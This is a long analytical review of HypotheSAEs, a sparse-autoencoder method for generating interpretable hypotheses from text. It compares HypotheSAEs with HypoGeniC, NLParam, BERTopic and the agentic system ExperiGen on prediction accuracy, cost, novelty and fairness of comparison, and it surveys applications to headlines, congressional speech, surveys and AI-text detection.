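Yelp is the only dataset on which another method predicted better than HypotheSAEs. HypoGeniC's 20 hypotheses had an R² of 0.775, against 0.755 for HypotheSAEs. Movva and colleagues object that HypoGeniC's strongest hypotheses restate the task. For example, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" has an R² of 0.67 by itself, but disappointed customers giving few stars is not a discovery. The objection is reasonable, and it shows that a higher R² does not always mean a better list of hypotheses. But it also applies to some of HypotheSAEs' hypotheses, such as the one about "mediocrity or averageness of food or experience", which has an R² of 0.31.

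### Time and cost

Movva and colleagues report the time taken to generate the Congress hypotheses and the cost at OpenAI's January 2025 prices. The times for HypotheSAEs include training the autoencoder on one graphics processor.

| Method | Training texts | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 114,000 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypotheSAEs, one unscored description per latent | 114,000 | 8 minutes | $0.15 |
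| HypotheSAEs | 114,000 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| HypoGeniC | 20,000 | 9.6 hours | $11.02 |
| NLParam | 20,000 | 15.1 hours | $69.92 |

HypoGeniC and NLParam are slow because they score their hypotheses by marking training texts, so their costs grow with the number of texts. The table leaves out the final test, which costs about $21 for every method at the GPT-5-mini price. With that included, HypoGeniC costs about $32 and HypotheSAEs about $22, so the difference in price matters much less than the difference in time. The gap would be much wider on a larger training set.

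### Was the comparison fair?

Movva and colleagues limited NLParam and HypoGeniC to 20,000 training texts, as the table shows, to keep each method within 50 times the time and cost of HypotheSAEs. The limit cut the Yelp data to a tenth and the Congress data to less than a fifth, but didn't affect the headlines, Wikipedia articles or bills, whose training sets are smaller. The limit probably explains little of the result, because the largest gap in significant hypotheses is on the headlines, and HypoGeniC beat HypotheSAEs on Yelp with only a tenth of the reviews. The original experiments with NLParam and HypoGeniC also used far fewer texts, at most 4,748 and 200 respectively.

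The choice of language model is a more serious problem for the comparison with HypoGeniC. GPT-4o wrote the hypotheses for the other three methods, but HypoGeniC uses one model both to propose hypotheses and to annotate, and Movva and colleagues left it at its default, the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A better model would probably have proposed better hypotheses. The team also ran HypoGeniC and NLParam with default settings, but tuned the autoencoder's size and sparsity on validation data for every dataset.

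The count of significant hypotheses can also include near-duplicates. Movva and colleagues chose a regression on all 20 hypotheses because it penalises redundancy. It does penalise exact copies, but two imperfect measures of the same thing can both be significant because each adds some information.

Suppose 30% of reviews complain about service, and these average 2 stars while the others average 4. Two descriptions, "rude staff" and "poor service", each fit 90% of the complaints and 5% of the other reviews, with independent errors. Reviews that fit neither description then average 4.0 stars, those that fit exactly one average 3.1, and those that fit both average 2.0. The regression gives each description a coefficient of about −1. With 10,000 reviews, both coefficients are highly significant, although the two descriptions refer to the same complaint.

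Overlap between hypotheses matters most on Yelp. The 15 significant HypotheSAEs hypotheses there cover about eight subjects, since six concern service or staff, two hygiene or food poisoning, and two enthusiasm. Grouped the same way, HypoGeniC's 12 cover about seven subjects and NLParam's 11 about nine. BERTopic's 12 cover 11, or seven if complaints about sushi, Chinese dishes, pasta, pizza and breakfast count as one. Another reader might group them differently, but on Yelp HypotheSAEs does not clearly find more distinct ideas than the other methods. On the headlines, its lead is much too large for overlap to explain, since only a few of its 15 hypotheses resemble each other and no other method has more than five.

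### What the conference version added

The conference version of the HypotheSAEs study has the same scores as the March 2025 preprint, but adds two experiments that help address some of these doubts.

In the first, Movva and colleagues removed the autoencoder and kept the rest of the pipeline. They tried three variants. In one, they used a Lasso to select 20 of the 1,536 numbers in the embedding. In another, they did the same after compressing the embedding to 256 numbers with principal component analysis, which summarises many correlated variables in fewer. In the third, they trained a network with 20 internal units to predict the outcome, much as NLParam does. GPT-4o then described the selected numbers or units in the usual way. The best variant produced 30 significant hypotheses out of 60, compared with 45 for the full pipeline, and its predictions were slightly worse.

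This is the cleanest evidence that the autoencoder helps, because the variants used the same texts, language models and description procedure. But the autoencoder isn't responsible for the whole lead. Thirty is already more than NLParam, BERTopic or HypoGeniC reached, so part of the advantage over them must come from the other steps or from using all the training texts.

In the second, three researchers in computational science rated each significant hypothesis on the headlines and Congress data for helpfulness and interpretability, and the majority decided. They rated 24 of the 30 HypotheSAEs hypotheses as helpful, 29 as interpretable and 23 as both. BERTopic came second with 7 rated as both, but it had only 11 significant hypotheses on these two datasets and NLParam had 13, so neither could have reached 23. The share of significant hypotheses rated as both was 77% for HypotheSAEs and 64%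 for BERTopic, a much smaller difference. The published acknowledgements thank three people for the ratings, one of whom had written a paper with three of the five researchers behind HypotheSAEs.

### HypoBench and other benchmarks

All these comparisons used language models from 2024. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides 194 datasets for comparing methods, covering 12 tasks. Three of the five researchers who built it also worked on HypoGeniC. Seven tasks use real texts, for example to predict which of two headlines gets more clicks, which argument is more persuasive, or whether a hotel review is fake. The other five are synthetic. For these, the researchers choose a rule, such as admitting students who have an A in mathematics and at least one publication, and a language model writes texts that fit it. The researchers make the rule harder to find by flipping some labels,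 adding irrelevant features, combining conditions or hiding the features in ordinary prose.

The best combination of method and model found 93.8% of the true hypotheses in the simplest synthetic datasets, but this fell to 38.8% as the difficulty rose. On the real tasks, the best approach had a language model draw on both the data and published research about the question. Giving the model hypotheses generated from data also produced better predictions than giving it no examples or only a few.

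HypoBench evaluates hypotheses mainly by how accurately a language model predicts the outcome for a new text when given the hypotheses. The model can also draw on its own knowledge of, say, fake reviews, so part of the accuracy may have nothing to do with the hypotheses. In HypotheSAEs, by contrast, a regression predicts the outcome from the yes-or-no marks alone.

The real datasets are also small for an autoencoder. Each has 700 to 1,600 examples from its main source, enough for only about 64 latents. Each also has up to about 1,100 examples from a different source to test whether the hypotheses generalise.

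A newer benchmark, *Before the Action* (2026), takes 988 cases from documents by experts in six fields, removes the conclusions, and asks 15 language models to propose hypotheses from what remains. It ranks the models by comparing their answers in pairs. The benchmark uses no labelled texts and tests how well models reason from a description of a situation, so it has little bearing on whether an autoencoder finds more predictors in 100,000 texts.

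### ExperiGen

Language-model agents that test their own ideas are the most direct challenge to HypotheSAEs. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system with two such agents, a Generator and an Experimenter.

1. The Generator receives a summary of the dataset, five randomly chosen examples and the list of hypotheses accepted so far. It proposes a new hypothesis that is plausible and different from those on the list.

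2. The Experimenter decides which features and covariates the test needs. It writes code for anything a program can count, such as length or the time of posting, and has a language model mark the texts for anything else, such as whether they cite evidence.

3. The Experimenter runs a statistical test and returns the p-value, the size of the effect and suggestions for improvement.

4. The Generator revises the hypothesis, for example by adding a condition or asking for a control, and the Experimenter tests it again. With T rounds, a hypothesis needs a p-value below the usual threshold divided by T.

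5. ExperiGen adds the accepted hypothesis with the most support to the list and starts again from step 1.

Unlike HypotheSAEs, ExperiGen can investigate a pattern further after finding it and use information outside the text. On Reddit's Change My View forum, where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind, ExperiGen found that first replies earned a delta 19.9% of the time and later replies 9.5%. Testing this requires comparing the posting times of all the replies in a thread, which an autoencoder on text embeddings cannot do.

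ExperiGen's list isn't always consistent with its results, though. In the Experimenter's tests, success fell steadily as replies got later, but one of the final hypotheses is that replies between 30 minutes and two hours do best and that earlier ones do slightly worse.

### The unanimous consent example

Sengupta and colleagues use the Congress data to show what follow-up tests can add. HypotheSAEs found that speeches with the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" tend to come from Republicans. ExperiGen found the same link and then tested it further. The phrase is procedural, and members of the majority party used it about 3.2 times as often as members of the minority. In a regression with both party and majority status, the coefficient was 0.28 for majority status and a non-significant 0.02 for party. In speeches from the 103rd Congress (1993–95), when Democrats had the majority, the link with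 party reversed. ExperiGen therefore rejected the hypothesis.

This supports the suspicion that the procedural hypotheses in the published HypotheSAEs results reflect who controlled the schedule. But Sengupta and colleagues describe their data inconsistently, in one place as speeches from 2005–07 and in another as 140,000 speeches from the 104th to 109th Congresses (1995–2007). The discrepancy matters because Republicans held both chambers throughout 2005–07, so no test on those years alone could separate party from majority status. Movva and colleagues had only those years, so a follow-up test on their data could not have revealed the problem. An agent might have suspected it from general knowledge, but would have needed speeches from other years to check.

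HypotheSAEs can also avoid this mistake if the data cover both Republican and Democratic majorities and the researcher anticipates the problem. With majority status as a covariate, the demeaned-reweighted-lasso of Xu and colleagues would weight the two kinds of session equally, and their opposite effects would roughly cancel. ExperiGen's advantage is that its agents proposed the covariate themselves.

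### ExperiGen against HypotheSAEs

Sengupta and colleagues compared ExperiGen with HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC on ten datasets, including five of the real tasks from HypoBench. Two of the datasets consist of images or page designs. All three methods used the language model Qwen3-32B to generate hypotheses. The table shows the accuracy on four of the text datasets with GPT-4o as the predicting model, and the number of significant hypotheses across all ten datasets. The bottom two rows show GPT-4o's accuracy without any hypotheses.

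| Method | Fake reviews | Headlines | Congress | Change My View | Significant, all ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExperiGen | 78.0% | 70.0% | 79.4% | 77.5% | 157 |
| HypoGeniC | 76.0% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 61.0% | 37 |
| HypotheSAEs | 62.9% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 59.2% | 76 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 65.0% | 68.2% | 73.7% | 65.0% | – |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 64.8% | 67.2% | 72.6% | 69.0% | – |

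ExperiGen found about twice as many significant hypotheses as HypotheSAEs, which found about twice as many as HypoGeniC. The second result is a useful replication, because a different team got nearly the same ratio as Movva and colleagues (45 to 20) on mostly different data.

HypotheSAEs does much worse on accuracy. HypoGeniC beat it on 14 of the 16 test sets (some datasets have a second test set from another source) and tied on one. Even GPT-4o with no hypotheses did better than HypotheSAEs on 12. HypotheSAEs beat HypoGeniC only on Congress, which has 40,000 training texts, many more than any other dataset. This fits the idea that an autoencoder pipeline needs a lot of data. On the small datasets, a language model that has already learned something about headlines and fake reviews has a large advantage.

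HypotheSAEs is therefore a poor choice for a user who only wants predictions from a small dataset. These scores matter less if the goal is to learn something new, because GPT-4o can guess the better headline without showing what makes it better.

There are several reasons to be cautious about ExperiGen's lead:

- The methods may not have had the same number of tries. ExperiGen has 21 significant headline hypotheses, more than the 20 that HypotheSAEs returned in total in its own published runs.
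- The counts for Congress vary within the same work. One comparison gives 20 significant hypotheses for ExperiGen, 12 for HypotheSAEs and 5 for HypoGeniC, and another gives 22, 15 and 5, not counting spurious ones.
- ExperiGen corrects for the number of rounds spent on one idea but not for the number of ideas. Thirty worthless ideas, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, would add 1.5 false hypotheses to the list on average. The counts in the table come from a further regression on held-out texts, which should remove most of these.
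- The Experimenter makes mistakes. When Sengupta and colleagues gave it published hypotheses to check, Qwen3-32B, the model in the main experiments, reached the right verdict on 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones.

Sengupta and colleagues also report that data scientists rejected fewer than 5% of the hypotheses that ExperiGen accepted, compared with 20–25% for the earlier methods. They call this rejection rate the false discovery rate, but it measures the data scientists' opinions, not the statistical quantity of that name.

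### What better language models change

Sengupta and colleagues tried several models as ExperiGen's Generator and kept the Experimenter the same. On headlines from a different source, accuracy rose from 63.5% with Qwen3-14B to 67.1% with GPT-4o and 70.2% with OpenAI's o3. On fake reviews, the same three models reached 61.3%, 70.8% and 73.1%. The larger models proposed more specific hypotheses, which are easier to test. Progress in language models should help ExperiGen more than HypotheSAEs, where a better language model can improve the descriptions and the marks but cannot add a concept that the autoencoder did not learn.

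However, a strong model still needs the data. When the Generator received only the names of the data fields and no example texts, the number of significant hypotheses fell from 18 to 5 for headlines and from 16 to 4 for fake reviews. When it proposed the same number of hypotheses all at once, without feedback from the tests, 10 and 9 were significant. Most of ExperiGen's advantage therefore comes from testing and revising, which a single prompt asking for ideas would not provide. This is consistent with the tests on bills by Xu and colleagues, where a newer model did not improve direct prompting.

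These results weaken Peng and colleagues' claim that methods other than autoencoders are less equipped to list unknown concepts. The claim fairly described the other methods available in 2025, but ExperiGen also produces long lists of hypotheses. Sengupta and colleagues searched the literature and found no earlier report of about 40% of the significant ones.

The autoencoder is still cheaper on large datasets. According to Sengupta and colleagues, marking texts for new features is the most expensive part of ExperiGen. At the repository's price for GPT-5-mini, marking 40,000 speeches for one feature costs about $3.50. Thirty ideas with four rounds each would cost about $420 if every round needed a new feature, compared with about a dollar to generate hypotheses with HypotheSAEs. An analyst could use HypotheSAEs to find 20 candidates and then have agents look for confounders in each, though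 none of these studies tested that combination.

### Expert review and a field experiment

Sengupta and colleagues asked five professors who study persuasion, language or human behaviour to each review five of ExperiGen's hypotheses about Change My View and the tests behind them. The professors rated 88% of the hypotheses as moderately or strongly novel and recommended 76% as research projects for a graduate student, counting "weak yes" answers. The abstract gives 70% instead of 76%. The mean rating for quality was 4.24 out of 5.

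The professors wrote 25 reviews of 10 hypotheses, although the abstract describes a review of 25 hypotheses. Sengupta and colleagues drew the 10 at random from those they had already classified as novel, so the selection partly explains the high novelty rating. The professors did not review any hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, so the study cannot show which method's hypotheses experts would prefer.

ExperiGen analysed data from a large consumer company and generated the hypothesis that sign-up forms convert better when they are horizontally centred and have a soft shadow. In a field experiment, the company split the visitors to a page equally between its usual design and one that followed the hypothesis. The new design produced 15,100 sign-ups and the usual one 3,400, an increase of 344% (p < 10⁻⁶).

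This is a stronger test than any that HypotheSAEs has had, because the team made a prediction and then ran an experiment. But the experiment changed the position and the shadow together, so we can't tell which one mattered. One success is also weak evidence of how often ExperiGen's hypotheses hold up, and this one concerned the layout of a form, not the wording of a text. For text features, the comparisons on held-out data remain the main evidence.

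## Predictors that earlier analyses had missed

Movva and colleagues claim to have made new discoveries about headlines and congressional speeches, two datasets that other researchers had already studied closely. A finding can be new because another method that searched the same texts did not list it, because it improves a prediction that already uses the other method's findings, or because specialists in the field did not know it.

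A description can improve on an earlier analysis's predictions even if it reveals little that the analysis hadn't already shown. Suppose there are 10,000 speech chunks, half from each party. In 500 of them the speaker criticises the oil industry, and 400 of those come from Democrats. Only 200 of the 500 contain the phrase "oil companies", and the rest name particular firms or talk about "big oil". A regression that counts only the phrase can't distinguish the other 300 from chunks on unrelated topics, so it gives them about a 49% chance of coming from a Democrat, when the true share is 80%. A description that fits all 500 chunks will improve the prediction and be highly significant in a regression that also includes the phrase count, but it wouldn't surprise anyone who had seen "oil companies" on a list of Democratic phrases.

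### The test against word counts

In 2016, Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Matt Taddy published a study of the two- and three-word phrases that mark a speaker as Republican or Democrat. Movva and colleagues took that study's full lists of 150 phrases per party and counted them in each speech. They also reran HypotheSAEs to generate 100 hypotheses instead of 20, and 33 of the 100 were significant.

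A regression on the phrase counts alone had an AUC of 0.61. Adding the 33 hypotheses raised it to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 stayed significant after controlling for the phrase counts. Some hypotheses express ideas that no short phrase could, such as the complaint that the government neglects needs at home while spending resources abroad.

Only 28 of the 100 proposals passed, compared with 15 of 20 in the main experiment. A longer list has to include weaker latents, and each proposal must meet a stricter threshold (0.0005 instead of 0.0025). Testing 100 proposals instead of 20 also costs five times as much, about $105 at the GPT-5-mini price.

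The phrase list was a fairly weak baseline. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy wanted to measure how differently the parties speak, not to predict the party behind a ten-sentence chunk, and many chunks probably contain few or none of the 300 phrases. If 60% of the chunks from each party contained none, then in 36% of all Republican-Democratic pairs neither chunk would contain any, and the regression could do no better than chance. A regression on every word in the speeches would have been a harder test. The result shows that the hypotheses add a lot to a published list of phrases, but not how much they would add to the best model based on word counts.

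### The test against language-model brainstorming

For the headlines, the comparison was with a more recent study that also aimed to generate hypotheses, *Words That Work* (Batista and Ross, 2024). It combined language models, machine learning and psychology experiments, starting from more than 60,000 headlines in over 32,000 randomised tests. According to *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), the method generates hypotheses by comparing real texts from the two ends of a score and describing what separates them. Batista and Ross then tested some of their hypotheses on new data from 1,600 randomised tests and more than 5,000 social media posts.

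Batista and Ross found that describing physical reactions raises engagement, that focusing on the positive side of human behaviour lowers it, and that mentioning multimedia such as videos or GIFs has a significant effect in both datasets but in opposite directions. Movva and colleagues compared their list with five hypotheses from this study, all of which Batista and Ross had checked with human annotators.

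GPT-4o-mini labeled the held-out headlines for those five hypotheses, and a regression on the labels had an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant.

HypotheSAEs has 15 hypotheses and Batista and Ross have five, but the gap in predictive performance is too large for that difference alone to explain. The best single hypothesis from HypotheSAEs has an AUC of 0.58, nearly as high as Batista and Ross's five combined. Batista and Ross also had an advantage, because their 60,000 headlines probably included some that Movva and colleagues held out. But they wanted hypotheses that would interest marketing researchers, and a hypothesis can do that without predicting many clicks.

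It is less impressive that all 15 stayed significant. Several of them closely resemble the findings of Batista and Ross:

| Batista and Ross | HypotheSAEs |
|---|---|
| Physical reactions raise engagement | Being surprised, shocked or unprepared (+0.16) |
| Positive human behaviour lowers engagement | Actions that benefit a community (−0.16) |
| Multimedia matters, in a direction that varies | Images (+0.26), videos (+0.13) |

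The members of each pair overlap but are not identical, and both can be significant, as with the near-duplicates on the Yelp list. Some of the extra information may therefore come from measuring a known idea better.

The multimedia result is also a reason to be cautious about the image and video hypotheses. Batista and Ross found that the effect reversed between two kinds of data, and Movva and colleagues tested their hypotheses only on Upworthy headlines.

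Both tests are also slightly biased towards HypotheSAEs, because Movva and colleagues added only the hypotheses that had already been significant. Dell and Rambachan warn that picking the best performers on a test set inflates their results on that set. The inflation should be slight with 4,400 headline pairs and 12,000 speech chunks.

### What the older predictors add

The opposite question is whether the older predictors contain something that HypotheSAEs missed. To answer it, an analyst would start with the new hypotheses and add the old ones:

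gain from new predictors = AUC(old and new) − AUC(old)

gain from old predictors = AUC(old and new) − AUC(new)

In their discussion of novelty, Movva and colleagues report the first gain but not the second. They also don't report how many of the 300 phrases or the five hypotheses stay significant. Readers can roughly estimate the second gain from the main experiment, which gives the AUC of the 20 hypotheses for each dataset.

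| Dataset | Old only | New only (20 hypotheses) | Old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Headlines | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The last two columns use slightly different sets of hypotheses. For the headlines, the combined regression uses the 15 significant hypotheses instead of all 20, so the five from Batista and Ross add about 0.01, or slightly more. For Congress, the combined regression uses the 33 significant hypotheses from the longer list, which should predict at least as well as the original 20. The phrases therefore add at most about 0.04, and perhaps nothing.

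On this estimate, HypotheSAEs captured most of the predictive information in the older predictors and found a lot that they had missed. An analyst who repeats the comparison on other data should report all three AUCs, because the gain from adding the new predictors can be the same whether they replace the old ones or complement them.

Some predictive information may be missing from both lists. Dell and Rambachan describe a measure called completeness, which compares the named hypotheses with a flexible model fitted directly to the text:

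C = (AUC of hypotheses − 0.5) / (AUC of flexible model − 0.5)

For the headlines, going from embeddings to latents alone lost 0.08 in AUC, so a regression on the embeddings must reach at least 0.77. Completeness is then at most 0.19 / 0.27, or about 70%. Dell and Rambachan report about 84% for Baron and colleagues' study of child protection case notes in Michigan. In that study, a language model compared notes with high and low predicted chances of the agency opening a case, and named five themes without using an autoencoder. The two percentages come from different problems, so they don't show which approach is better, but they show that a short list of named features can miss a good part of the signal.

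### Which findings other methods shared

Movva and colleagues published tables of the significant hypotheses from the four methods they compared. The table below sorts the 30 from HypotheSAEs on the headlines and speeches by whether BERTopic, NLParam or HypoGeniC also had a significant hypothesis on the same idea. The sorting is a matter of judgment, and another reader might place a few differently.

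| Dataset | Clear counterpart | Loose counterpart | No counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | surprise (two hypotheses), questions to the reader, videos, female subject, male subject | discomfort or embarrassment, benefits to a community | images, looking or seeing, superlatives, offensive behaviour, politics, collective responsibility, the environment |
| Congress | unanimous consent, committee hearings, scheduling of votes, immigration, government spending, reform, criticism of government policy, criticism of Republican leaders | the Iraq war, civil rights figures | military or political victories, freedom, economic growth, the national debt, tax breaks for the wealthy |
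| Both | 14 | 4 | 12 |

Where the methods overlap, they usually agree on the size of the effect. Three methods found that questions lower clicks, with separation scores of −0.12, −0.12 and −0.11. Three found that talk of immigration points to a Republican, with scores of 0.15, 0.13 and 0.18. This agreement gives some confidence in the descriptions, though the same model marked the same held-out texts for all of them.

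The 12 hypotheses without a counterpart are mostly weak predictors. Only one of them, about collective human responsibility, has an AUC above 0.53 on its own, compared with seven of the 14 that have a clear counterpart. This is expected, because any method can easily find a strong, common pattern. HypotheSAEs is useful mainly for finding rarer patterns, some of which strongly predict the outcome when they occur. For example, no other method listed criticism of tax breaks for the wealthy, although its separation score is −0.44.

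Small changes in a hypothesis's wording can reverse which party it predicts, so a researcher should not treat two hypotheses as the same finding just because they share a topic. HypotheSAEs links discussion of government spending to Democrats (−0.09), while BERTopic links debates on earmarks and the spending process to Republicans (+0.05). Mentions of freedom or liberty lean slightly Republican, but HypoGeniC's hypothesis about defending civil liberties against the government leans strongly Democratic (−0.29).

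HypotheSAEs also missed predictors that other methods found. NLParam reported that puns lower clicks and that speeches with numerical data lean Democratic, and neither finding has a counterpart on the HypotheSAEs lists. Sengupta and colleagues used a system of agents to propose that headlines with a cause-and-effect structure, such as those starting with "Why", attract more readers. Puns, numerical data and sentence structure are matters of form, which a text embedding may represent less clearly than subject matter. They also proposed that words like "secret" and "shocking" help a headline win, which is close to the surprise hypothesis.

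### What specialists already knew

Specialists had studied the Upworthy headlines for years, so several of the findings can be compared with published results. Robertson and colleagues reported in 2023 that negative words in a headline raise clicks. Their data covered 105,000 headlines and 370 million impressions, and sadness seemed to matter more than anger, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Dolan (2024), in *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption study suggests*, puts the effect at 2.3% more clicks for each additional negative word.

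Movva and colleagues say that HypotheSAEs confirms this finding and makes it more precise. Situations that evoke discomfort or embarrassment and responses to offensive behaviour raise clicks, while initiatives that benefit a community lower them. These statements are more useful to an editor than a count of negative words.

The list also suggests a limit to the earlier finding. Headlines about environmental problems are presumably often negative, yet they lose more often than other headlines (−0.15). Perhaps negative stories attract readers when they are about people but not when they are about large public problems. Nobody has tested this directly, and it would make a good experiment. Sadness, the emotion that stood out in the earlier study, does not appear on the HypotheSAEs list.

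In *The Language That Drives Engagement* (2024), Banerjee and Urminsky grouped measures of text into psychological constructs and tested what earlier research predicted about each. They found that emotionally intense words raise engagement. Movva and colleagues offer a narrower claim, that references to surprise and shock raise engagement, as a more usable version of this finding. They did not test whether surprise accounts for all of the effect of emotional intensity or only part of it.

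Banerjee and Urminsky also found that the cues in earlier research and industry advice affected clicks, but not always in the direction suggested. A specialist who knows that a feature matters may therefore still learn from whether it raises or lowers clicks. Questions to the reader are a doubtful example. The Engaging News Project had already found in an experiment that question headlines slightly lowered how much people expected to engage with the news, although editors might expect a question to draw people in. HypotheSAEs extended that result from expected engagement to actual clicks.

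The congressional findings are harder to call new, because many of them reflect who held power in 2005–07, when Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency. The three procedural hypotheses probably identify the Senate majority. Three more, on criticism of government policy, Republican leaders and the handling of the Iraq war, describe what an opposition party does. The hypothesis about the national debt and the debt limit may also describe opposition behavior, since House Republicans resisted raising the limit in 2011, under a Democratic president. A political scientist could therefore have predicted six or seven of the 15 hypotheses from the election results. The hypotheses on immigration and on tax breaks for the wealthy look more like lasting differences between the parties, but they would not surprise a political scientist either.

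Movva and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both had experts rate how helpful the hypotheses were, but not how new. Movva and colleagues' claim of novel discoveries therefore rests on the two regressions and their own reading of earlier work. Dell and Rambachan list several open questions for the field, including whether a method should have to produce hypotheses that are new compared with known features or existing theory.

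Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) show one way to test for novelty. They trained a model to predict from mug shots which defendants judges would detain, and also paid people to guess. The model's predictions contained information beyond those guesses and beyond the facial features researchers already knew about. An analyst working with text could ask specialists to predict which headline in a pair wins, or whether each candidate feature raises or lowers the outcome, before showing them the results. An effect that most of the specialists predicted wrongly would count as new.

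### Inflation and survey answers

Dell and Rambachan call HypotheSAEs an increasingly popular tool, but all four works they cite for this have at least one author from the original team. Their own lecture at the National Bureau of Economic Research contains an independent test.

Dell and Rambachan ran the pipeline on 2,951 survey answers that Andre and colleagues had collected about the causes of inflation. The outcome was the inflation that each respondent expected. They held out 589 answers and kept the 20 latents that best predicted expectations. The table gives the R² on the held-out answers.

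| Predictors | Number of predictors | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded covariates only | 10 | 0.108 |
| Covariates and 20 named concepts | 30 | 0.147 |
| Covariates and activations of the 20 latents | 30 | 0.167 |
| Covariates and hand-coded features | 489 | 0.184 |

The 20 concepts add 0.039 to the R², about half of the 0.076 that the 479 hand-coded features add. The latents themselves add 77% as much as the hand-coded features, so replacing their activations with descriptions loses about a third of their contribution. Dell and Rambachan report how well the concepts predict together, but not how many of the 20 would pass a significance test.

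To look for new ideas, they matched each concept with the most similar hand-coded feature. Monetary policy, the energy crisis, government spending and supply chains all had close matches. Some concepts that predicted expectations had none, including blame directed at Biden, often by nickname, and complaints about pipeline shutdowns or government "giveaways". Using a nickname for the president probably reflects a respondent's politics more than their theory of inflation, but the hand-coding had not captured it. No row of the table combines the hand-coded features with the concepts, so it is unclear whether the unmatched concepts improve on the hand-coding. Carlson's re-analyses of other experiments gave a similar mix, which *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* describes as replications, refinements and new discoveries.

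### Identity and health

*In your own words* (Wang, Saperstein and Pierson, 2026) applied the approach to a survey of 1,004 Americans who described their race, gender and sexual orientation in a few sentences each. Pierson helped develop HypotheSAEs. The team trained a separate autoencoder with 32 latents for each subject and had a language model describe every latent. They then dropped descriptions that were inaccurate or concerned only writing style. This left 81 themes from the 96 latents, with 26 for race, 27 for gender and 28 for sexual orientation. The team did not select themes by whether they predicted an outcome.

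Unlike Movva and colleagues, the team published a comparison of the language model's annotations with human ones. Human annotators and the model marked the same 100 answers for 24 themes, with a median agreement of κ = 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement was highest for race (0.77) and lowest for gender (0.54), so weak associations with the gender themes are less reliable.

Wang and colleagues predicted six outcomes: life satisfaction, physical health, mental health, income, perceived discrimination and how important the identity is to the person. For each, they compared a regression on standard categories, such as "Asian" or "bisexual", with one that also included the themes. They adjusted R² for the number of predictors and corrected for multiple tests.

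| Outcome | Race themes | Gender themes | Sexual orientation themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | – |
| Physical health | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | – |
| Life satisfaction | – | 1.5 times | – |
| Importance of the identity | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |

Each gain the team highlights is the adjusted R² with the themes divided by the adjusted R² without them. Ratios can make small gains look large, since a rise from 0.02 to 0.04 would be reported as a 2-fold gain. Standard categories are also a weak baseline because they contain nothing from the written answers.

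Some of the themes in Wang and colleagues' analysis match questions that researchers already ask, such as whether a person is an immigrant, how masculine or feminine their interests are, and whom they are attracted to. Others suggest questions that surveys rarely include, such as whether people feel they belong to their racial group, or whether their gender identity changes over time. People who wrote that they did not fully belong reported worse health. But Wang and colleagues say that earlier social science supports all the associations they highlight. The analysis is new to specialists mainly because it shows that people raised these subjects unprompted and that a survey could measure them.

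They also read 100 answers on each subject to find ideas their own method had missed. Most of these were rare. Discrimination and racial privilege each appeared in 5% of the answers about race, and dating appeared in 9% of those about sexual orientation. Training with 64 latents recovered many of these ideas but also produced more duplicates. This kind of reading is a low-effort version of the reverse test, and it works even when no earlier list of predictors exists.

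Three topic models produced poorer themes from the same answers. LDA, an older method based on word counts, produced themes that fitted only one person or were incoherent lists of words. BERTopic left many answers out. TopicGPT, which has a language model write the topics, grouped most answers on race and gender under a few broad headings.

### Text written by AI

Sparse autoencoders have also been used recently to detect AI-written text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) wanted a detector whose decisions a teacher or an editor could inspect. Citing HypotheSAEs as a model, they took autoencoders that Google had trained on its language model Gemma 2 2B and trained them further on 610,000 texts by people and by AI systems. A language model described each latent and then used the description to predict how strongly the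 latent would be active on 50 documents. The researchers kept only latents whose predicted and actual activity had a correlation of at least 0.7, and fitted a Lasso-type regression to those.

They compared this classifier with a version of Gemma fine-tuned as a detector and with a regression on more than 930 hand-designed style features, such as punctuation and parts of speech. The table gives the AUC on texts similar to the training data and on two collections that differ from it.

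| Detector | Similar texts | Shared-task test set | RAID benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed style features | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Described latents | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

The latents contain predictors that the hand-designed features miss. They also hold up better than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar texts, a more favourable result than Kantamneni and colleagues found for autoencoders. However, the main comparison leaves out logistic regression on Gemma's internal values, a simple method that did very well in their tests. The final classifier uses the latents' activations rather than an annotator's marks, so its accuracy doesn't show that the descriptions alone would predict as well. It also doesn't show whether people who study AI writing already knew these signs.

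Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to study language models' own answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the answers of different models and reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B formats information as tables more often than a Qwen3 model does. A user of both models might have noticed that. A less obvious hypothesis is that GPT-OSS-120B's answers more often contain corrupted characters, a problem that a developer could trace and fix.

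Movva and other members of the original team also studied the human preference data that companies use to train language models. The outcome is which of two answers a person preferred, so the data are paired, like the headlines. Peng and colleagues describe the results as unsafe and surprising, because people often preferred toxic answers. A developer who assumed that raters penalised toxicity would want to know this before training a model on their choices.
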